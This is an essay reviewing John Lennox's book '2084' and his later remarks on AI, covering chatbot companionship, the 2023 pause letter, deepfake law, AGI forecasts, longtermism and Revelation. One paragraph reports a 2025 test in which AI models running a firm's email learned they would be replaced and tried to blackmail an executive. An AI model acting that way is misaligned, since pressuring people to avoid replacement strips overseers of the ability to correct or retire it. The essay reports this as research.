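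Adults do this too. Elon University researchers report that 27 percent of American internet users turn to chatbots for significant emotional or social purposes (*Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 2026). About half of these users said talking to a chatbot made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, according to a South Korean news report (Kim, *I Like You Better Than People*, 2026).

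In the Gallup survey, 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so these results do not show that chatbots are replacing friends. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a single survey cannot establish whether using chatbots this way caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

The evidence on grooming differs somewhat from Lennox's prediction that people would use chatbots to reach children. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Because the rules permitted these conversations, no criminal had to misuse the chatbots. This strengthens Lennox's case for regulating the companies as well as punishing offenders.

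### From competent models to a moratorium

Discussing ChatGPT in the reader's guide, Lennox writes that the "competence of such systems" leads to fears that AI will escape human control, and that these fears have led "many of the heavyweights in the AI industry" to call for a moratorium on research. His summary doesn't explain why the ability to write a good essay would make a program impossible to control, and the connection isn't obvious.

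He supplies much of it elsewhere, in discussing systems whose goals do not match those of the people using them. Such a system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent, because it pursues the wrong goal more effectively. It does not need to be conscious, so this fear is compatible with Lennox's belief that chatbots understand nothing. In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of the idea, in which its researchers put models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many of the models tried to blackmail him.

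Lennox's comparison with Genesis fits less well. He suggests in chapter 13 that the first humans' rebellion against God has led people to worry that AI might rebel against its makers. But Adam and Eve knew they were disobeying. Lennox thinks machines have no minds, so on his view AI could not rebel in that sense, though it could still do great damage by following badly chosen instructions.

The best-known call for a moratorium is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During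 the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, audits, labels for AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

The letter called for a narrower pause than the "moratorium on research" that Lennox describes. It explicitly excluded a pause on AI development in general and encouraged research to make existing systems safer and easier to understand.

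More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, whose textbook Lennox relies on; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Musk; and Harari, Lennox's main opponent in the book. "Heavyweights" fairly describes some of them, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Two months later, those three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not mention a pause.

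No major laboratory announced the pause that the signatories wanted, and no government imposed one. Musk announced xAI in July 2023. Governments did pay more attention, and in November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety.

### The Asilomar principles and a Christian manifesto

Lennox calls existing regulation "totally inadequate and lagging behind". His website lists the "urgent need for regulation and control" after ChatGPT as one of the book's subjects, and in chapter 7 he discusses legislation "to control errant AIs". For the moral content of such legislation, he looks to the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference in California. They cover safety, privacy, shared prosperity and human control, and oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons. The first edition already quoted fourteen of them.

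In chapter 12, Lennox sets a Christian manifesto with the same aim beside the Asilomar principles. It rests on his belief in the God-given dignity of every person. The eleventh Asilomar principle also requires AI to respect "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity", so the requirements for engineers overlap, but the justifications differ. The Asilomar principles are based on widely shared values, and a Christian can fairly ask what happens when people stop sharing them. Lennox's justification is firmer for believers. A parliament with members of many faiths and none could hardly write it into law, but could still agree on most of the rules.

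Neither the Asilomar principles nor the 2023 letter has a means of enforcement. Lennox warned in the first edition that having a list of ethical principles is different from getting people to own them in their "hearts, minds, and behaviour". Musk's record supports this warning. He endorsed the principles and signed the letter, but his company then released the chatbot that digitally undressed people in photographs.

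In a later interview, Christian Today's *John Lennox warns of dangers of AI in the wrong hands*, Lennox calls totalitarian government the "major danger", especially for missionaries in closed countries. But those governments would also have to write and enforce the rules, so a case for regulation on his terms must include limits on the state.

### The law since 2024

The European Union's AI Act sets some limits of this kind. It came into force in August 2024, shortly before the book appeared, and since February 2025 it has banned social scoring by governments and companies. Since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks.

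Legislators have moved fastest on deepfakes. Lennox complains that Britain criminalised deepfake pornography only in 2024 and that the United States had no federal offence. In England and Wales, a specific ban on sharing such images took effect in January 2024, and in 2025 Parliament extended the ban to making them. In May 2025 the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. The Federal Trade Commission explains in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) that online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a request.

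Lennox doubted that guardrails could contain a trade so anonymous and easy to join. Law enforcement has had some success against it. The US Justice Department seized sites with fake nudes of famous women in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In October, American and French authorities seized two more sites and arrested a suspected administrator, according to Johnson's *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (2026).

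Good laws against the tools themselves are harder to write. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block the ban. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who thinks the tools are vile, argues that the law is unconstitutional. The law applies even when the person pictured has consented, and its definition of "intimate parts" includes the inner thigh. In September a judge ruled against xAI, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, Techdirt reported.

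California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. When a company knows that a user is a child, it must regularly remind the child that they are talking to a machine and take steps to keep sexual material from them. Lennox's charge that regulation lags behind was fair in 2024. It is less true of deepfakes now, though laws vary widely between countries and between American states.

In his guide, Lennox says only that autonomous weapons raise many ethical problems needing urgent attention. The first edition made the main point by citing the defence scholar Michael Horowitz's remark that an unpredictable malfunction is more serious in a weapons system than in a Google search.

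### Omissions and dated examples

Barczi's complaint that the book ignores AI's energy use has become more serious. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Lennox thanks God for technology that gives hearing to the deaf and sight to the blind, and a Christian account of caring for creation should also consider the resources that technology uses.

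Dann Zinke, a Goodreads reviewer, finds the descriptions of AI "usually too vague to be helpful". The criticism is fair for the discussion of control, where "errant AIs" could mean anything from a faulty chatbot to a runaway superintelligence, which need different laws. Another reviewer, Steve, points out that Lennox mentions Microsoft's assistant Cortana, although Microsoft had dropped the Windows app in August 2023, more than a year before the book came out. The mistake matters little because Lennox's argument doesn't depend on Cortana. A third reader, Rob, expects descriptions of particular products to date quickly and values the book for explaining what the people who build them believe.

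## Whether Lennox changed his mind about AGI

Lennox worries more about AI in 2026 than he did in 2020, and he rates its abilities much higher. He still denies that a machine could have a mind, and he has given no date for AGI.

| Date | On AGI | Danger he puts first |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | "Very little" reason to expect it | Surveillance |
| December 2023 (lecture) | A "flawed" project, mainly for religious reasons | No clear order: takeover, unemployment, deepfakes |
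| 2024 (second edition) | Speculative and distant; may never arrive | No clear order, but surveillance gets the most new space |
| August 2025 | No forecast; machines unlikely ever to be conscious | Deception, along with loss of control |
| February 2026 | "More speculative" than narrow AI, though the impossible keeps happening | Loss of jobs, then systems nobody can control |
| June 2026 | No forecast in press coverage | Power in the hands of companies and governments |
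| September 2026 | No forecast in press coverage | The decline of reading |

### From science fiction to signs of agency

When the first edition came out, Lennox told Mind Matters News that there was "very little" reason to think machines would become smarter than people. He said fast progress could hide a "huge barrier", consciousness, which nobody was any closer to understanding. He saw no evidence that engineers would produce enhanced superhumans or silicon "life". He agreed that surveillance was the "much greater danger", because it used narrow AI that already existed.

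In *John Lennox: How AI Raises the Stakes for All of Us*, an excerpt from pages 95 to 97 of the first edition, Lennox suggested that scientists who build AI systems make more cautious predictions than people who don't. As an example of a grandiose claim, he cited the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had told a TED audience that AI was "a new form of life". Lennox still thought AI could cause problems at least as great as those of nuclear energy.

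Lennox had used the builders' caution to cast doubt on the bolder claims, but that point has not lasted. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Lennox quoted him in a lecture published that December. In August 2025, Lennox told the podcaster David Perell that some leading figures "seem to be running scared" of losing control (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), and their alarm was now his main evidence that something was wrong.

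In the 2023 lecture, Lennox calls the AGI project "flawed" because God has already conquered death through Jesus and because nobody can build a utopia while ignoring human sin. In Bible Gateway's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, he says much the same when discussing the first edition, calling the transhumanist agenda "doomed to failure". A reader could agree with all of this and still expect a machine that does every job better than people. Lennox raised a technical doubt only when answering a question from the lecture audience. He was sympathetic to Penrose's view that the mind does some things no algorithm can, and said that nobody could ever put those into a machine.

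In the 2024 edition, Lennox reports that some people expect AGI "certainly by 2084", but adds that only narrow AI exists so far and writes of reaching AGI "if we ever get there". Wray, the Goodreads reviewer who quotes these passages, nevertheless reads him as concluding that AGI is impossible, and agrees. The difference is largely in how they define AGI. Wray takes it to mean a machine with "a genuinely human level of intelligence". Lennox comes close to ruling that out, since he thinks real understanding requires consciousness and that an "impassable gulf" will always separate people from their machines. But his own definition requires only that a system replicate everything human intelligence can do. A simulation could meet that definition, and he leaves that possibility open.

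In August 2025 Lennox still classed ChatGPT as narrow AI, "with all its successes". He told Perell that machines were not conscious, "nor are they ever likely to be". He called deception "the major problem" and gave deepfakes as his example.

The biggest change in tone came in February 2026, when Peter Saunders of the International Christian Medical and Dental Association interviewed Lennox. In The Singju Post's *God, AI and the End of History* (2026), he again described AGI as "more speculative" and open to hype. But when Saunders asked what AI could not do, Lennox first warned that things people call impossible one day turn out to be possible the next. Predicting how proteins fold had been an open problem for fifty years until Demis Hassabis's team at Google DeepMind solved it. Lennox also described a software developer who told an AI what he wanted from an app, left for some hours, and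 returned to find it written and tested. He said most people had until then regarded AI as a tool, but it was now showing signs of agency "in a very restricted but real sense".

He also came to think more highly of ChatGPT's creative work. In the spring 2023 podcast *John Lennox Unlocks the Truth about AI, Consciousness, and God*, he called it impressive "when it doesn't have to be creative". Three years later he asked it for a film scene to illustrate a saying of Jesus. It produced one in about thirty seconds, then offered directions for the cameras. He called the result "absolutely brilliant and usable".

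These examples are hard to reconcile with Lennox's definition of narrow AI as a system that does "one and only one thing". A program that can plan a film, write an app and test it does more than one thing in any ordinary sense. If he keeps counting such programs as narrow, AGI will remain speculative no matter what they learn to do.

Lennox's forecasts about work have become more alarming, partly because he paraphrased a warning loosely. He told Saunders that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI might take over half of all white-collar jobs within two years. Amodei's warning was about entry-level white-collar jobs, over one to five years.

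*Christian Apologist* (2026), The Diary Of CEO's page for its 4 June episode, says in the producers' words that Lennox will reveal "why no machine can ever replicate your consciousness". Christian Today quotes Lennox himself as saying that "machines do not think", a claim about present machines. His main political warning was of a "colossal power grab" by people who say they want ethical controls but must first get on with their research. In September he spoke with the apologist Wes Huff at a Christian conference in Nashville. According to Klett's *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*, his greatest worry there was that young people who get instant answers from language models will stop reading, including the Bible, and end in "spiritual starvation".

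Lennox partly tailors his warnings to his audience. The conference was about Scripture, and Saunders's viewers included many doctors, whose work AI may soon do. A change in which danger he ranks first is therefore weak evidence that he has changed his mind. His remarks about agency are better evidence, because they concern what the machines can do.

### Crookes's missing model and Fry's hedgehog

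Two of the most sceptical passages in the 2024 edition are older than a reader might assume. In one, Danny Crookes, professor of computer engineering at Queen's University Belfast, says that computers still cannot turn a physical situation into an abstract one they can reason about, or build and hold an internal model of the world. He thinks human-like intelligence is "a long, long way" off, and he suspects that progress in "real AI" has slowed.

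Mind Matters News read part of this passage back to Lennox in June 2020, including the line that there are "reasons to doubt if we will ever get there", so at least that part was in the first edition, more than two years before ChatGPT. Lennox reprinted it in 2024, and Wray quotes it as a description of AI today.

The other passage is from the mathematician Hannah Fry's 2018 book *Hello World*. She compares worrying about evil AI to worrying about overcrowding on Mars, and says researchers are a long way from "hedgehog-level intelligence" and have not "managed to get past worm". It is unclear whether Lennox quoted the passage in the first edition, but it was six years old by the second. Fry was referring to a real worm with 302 neurons, which scientists were trying to simulate on a computer. In October 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working computer model of a fruit fly's brain,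 which has more than 100,000 neurons.

Experiments on neural networks count against Crookes's claim about internal models. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could work out from the model's internal activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Wes Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that a general language model's internal activity encoded the approximate locations of cities.

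Such models can be poor. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi journeys in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed about 1 percent of the streets, its success rate fell to 67 percent. Crookes could fairly have called AI's picture of the world patchy, but he said that AI fundamentally lacks one, and the Othello experiment alone is enough to refute that.

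Abstraction is harder to test. One attempt is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a system sees a few coloured grids, infers the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, soon after the book came out, while earlier language models had scored close to zero. But the puzzles are simple diagrams, and real physical situations are much messier.

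AI systems also settled famous mathematical problems in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. In December, Anthropic published a paper in which its model Claude solved the invariant subspace problem. According to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), Claude did this by constructing a counterexample, a new kind of operation on an infinite-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space or find one in nature. Crookes thought AI could not reason about objects "that exist only in our minds", but this is a clear case of AI doing so.

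The proofs don't resolve his other problem, because a mathematical question is already abstract. Fry's hedgehog comparison also still has some force, since a hedgehog finds food and avoids danger outdoors in ways that would challenge most robots, but it is badly out of date as a measure of reasoning.

Lennox draws a stronger conclusion from Crookes than Crookes did. He writes that machines have no minds and so "simply do not have this capacity" to form mental models. If a mental model must by definition be conscious, no experiment can prove him wrong, but his claim then implies no limit on what a machine can achieve and no longer addresses the engineering problem that Crookes described.

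### Longtermism and the poor

The preface links longtermism to spending on preventing existential risks, and does not attack it. The view's best-known defender is the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, author of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Muehlenberg reports that by page 177 Lennox is linking longtermism to the Nazi attempt to create Aryan supermen and the Soviet attempt to create a "New Man".

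He had set out his moral objection in the 2023 lecture, where he read a passage that he credited to Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the passage, reducing existential risk is priority "one, two, three and four", and relieving global poverty is a feel-good project that wastes money. Lennox called this immoral and "a complete denial" of the command to love your neighbour. He took the passage to mean that the rich would neglect the poorer two-thirds of the world and pay clever people in the West to develop posthuman beings.

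Bostrom wrote only part of the passage. The line about priorities comes from a 2003 paper, which presents it as a conclusion for "standard utilitarians". In 2013 he warned against spending scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, combined the two remarks in a 2021 essay for *Aeon* and added the examples of poverty and animal suffering. Lennox's wording matches Torres's. But Torres was describing a plausible consequence of Bostrom's argument, so correcting the quotation does not answer the objection.

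MacAskill answers that future people matter a great deal, but their interests need not always outweigh those of people alive now. Parents can care most about their own children without ignoring strangers, and a generation can care most about people alive now without ignoring its descendants. He also favours measures that help both groups, such as clean energy and preparation for pandemics. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which began as a campaign against global poverty and whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity.

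This is a good defence of the moderate view in his book, but it works less well for "strong longtermism", which MacAskill has defended with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In a 2019 draft they suggested that people could often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred years when judging it, except to break ties. They later dropped the sentence, but a donor who accepts that reasoning will rarely buy mosquito nets if the same money might make extinction slightly less likely, and in that case Lennox's fear for the poor is justified.

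Lennox is less fair about what longtermists fund. Bostrom has supported both longtermism and transhumanism, but a person can hold either view without the other. Many longtermists pay for research on keeping AI under human control, which Lennox also wants.

In chapter 10, Lennox also describes "Anthropocene anti-humanists" (p. 171), who, unlike longtermists, welcome human extinction because they think people have ruined the planet. He cites the philosopher David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*. Benatar is an awkward example because he mainly argues that being born harms the person born, whatever happens to nature.

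### Harari and the image of God

Lennox's case against Harari has hardly changed in six years. Harari expects people in this century to treat death as a technical problem and to re-engineer their bodies and minds for lasting happiness. Lennox's stock reply is "You're too late", because God solved the problem by raising Jesus from the dead. Stonestreet and Carico, in *Sober Minded in the Age of AI*, quote him using it again in a recent podcast. He adds that people who want to become gods are following the snake's suggestion in Genesis 3, whereas in Christianity God becomes human.

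This contrast clearly explains how the two hopes differ, but it will persuade only readers who believe in the resurrection. It also makes Harari sound more like a campaigner than he is. Lennox speaks of "their plan", while Harari writes in *Homo Deus* that he is making a historical prediction and that pursuing these projects might be a mistake.

Lennox's belief that God made people in his image also limits which technologies he accepts. In Mind Matters' 2020 podcast *John Lennox: False Assumptions in the Hype over AI*, he was grateful for glasses and hearing aids, including future ones that surgeons might implant in the head. But he opposed changing the germline, the genes that pass to later generations. C. S. Lewis had warned that such changes would produce an artefact rather than a human being.

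But if doctors correct a gene for a fatal disease in an embryo, the child still has human parents who, in Lennox's own terms, have begotten it, so calling the child an artefact seems wrong. Lewis's other worry, that one generation would gain power over all later ones, is a better reason for caution.

### Revelation and Prometheus

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about the Omega Team, which secretly builds an AI named Prometheus. Prometheus earns its first money through an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and it eventually runs the world. Tegmark also imagines a government that makes everyone wear a security bracelet that tracks them, listens to their conversations and can inject them with poison.

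Lennox compares Tegmark's scenario with chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the Bible. A beast rules the earth, and a second beast makes people worship an image of the first. Those who refuse are killed, and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark on the right hand or forehead. Lennox was struck by the resemblance in 2020 and has returned to it in the interviews since. He argues that people who take Tegmark's scenario seriously should also consider the biblical one, which he thinks has far more evidence behind it.

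It is odd for Lennox to rely on Tegmark, whom he accuses of "a bit of hype". Tegmark's Prometheus story is a thought experiment about what might happen, so it cannot confirm a prophecy. Lennox calls the story and the prophecy "almost identical", but the beast wants worship, while Tegmark's rulers want control and justify the bracelet as a way to fight crime and help in medical emergencies.

Lennox says he finds such scenarios in "completely non-Christian sources". Yet one person he consulted was Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. Thiel agreed that technology was moving towards totalitarianism and that the Bible described something similar. Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist, so his view was not independent of Revelation.

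Several Goodreads reviewers who liked the rest of the 2024 edition object to this part. Stephen Wallace, who describes himself as a Christian mathematician, thinks Lennox takes prophecy very literally and forces it into a modern setting, as though a first-century author had been writing mainly about the twenty-first century. He recalls earlier interpreters who matched the European Union to a biblical vision, until it admitted too many countries to fit. Dann Zinke says many of the conclusions depend on premillennialism, the belief that Christ will return before a thousand-year reign on earth. Logan Almy finds sections of the book excellent but thinks it goes badly wrong on the end times.

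Lennox has since given a partial answer. He told Saunders that Revelation is about the first century, the future and patterns that recur throughout history, and that people had discredited it by "trying to pin everything down". He has also become more careful about China's social credit system, his main real-world parallel to the mark. He now calls it "very complex" and says it is "only working on certain parts", although he still says citizens start with 300 points. None of this answers Wallace's main objection that Christians have better biblical arguments about human nature and don't need to speculate about the beast.

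The 2025 book *God, AI and the End of History* develops this material, but it is an exposition of Revelation, and the 2024 edition of *2084* remains Lennox's latest book on AI. Lennox says the 2025 book's title has misled people. His publishers liked the passages on technology and wanted them in the title. How I Write's *John Lennox: What AI Reveals About Being Human*, the page for Perell's interview, presents the 2025 book as being about what the Bible says about AI.

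The book's main addition is a way of reading Revelation's symbols. Lennox argues that every symbol stands for something real even though it is not literal, just as Jesus was not a wooden door when he called himself one. Revelation mentions the coming of God or Christ three times in its first chapter and three times in its last, and Lennox thinks this hope frames the judgements in between. He connects the brutal beast with Orwell's oppression, and the seductive figure of Babylon with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people come to love what controls them.

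In the 2023 lecture, Lennox asked whether the speaking image in Revelation might be an artificial general intelligence "or something even more sinister", and left the question open. He now stresses that 666, the number of the beast, is "the number of a man". A human dictator could use existing narrow AI to track citizens and control what they buy, so this reading of Revelation does not depend on anyone building AGI.
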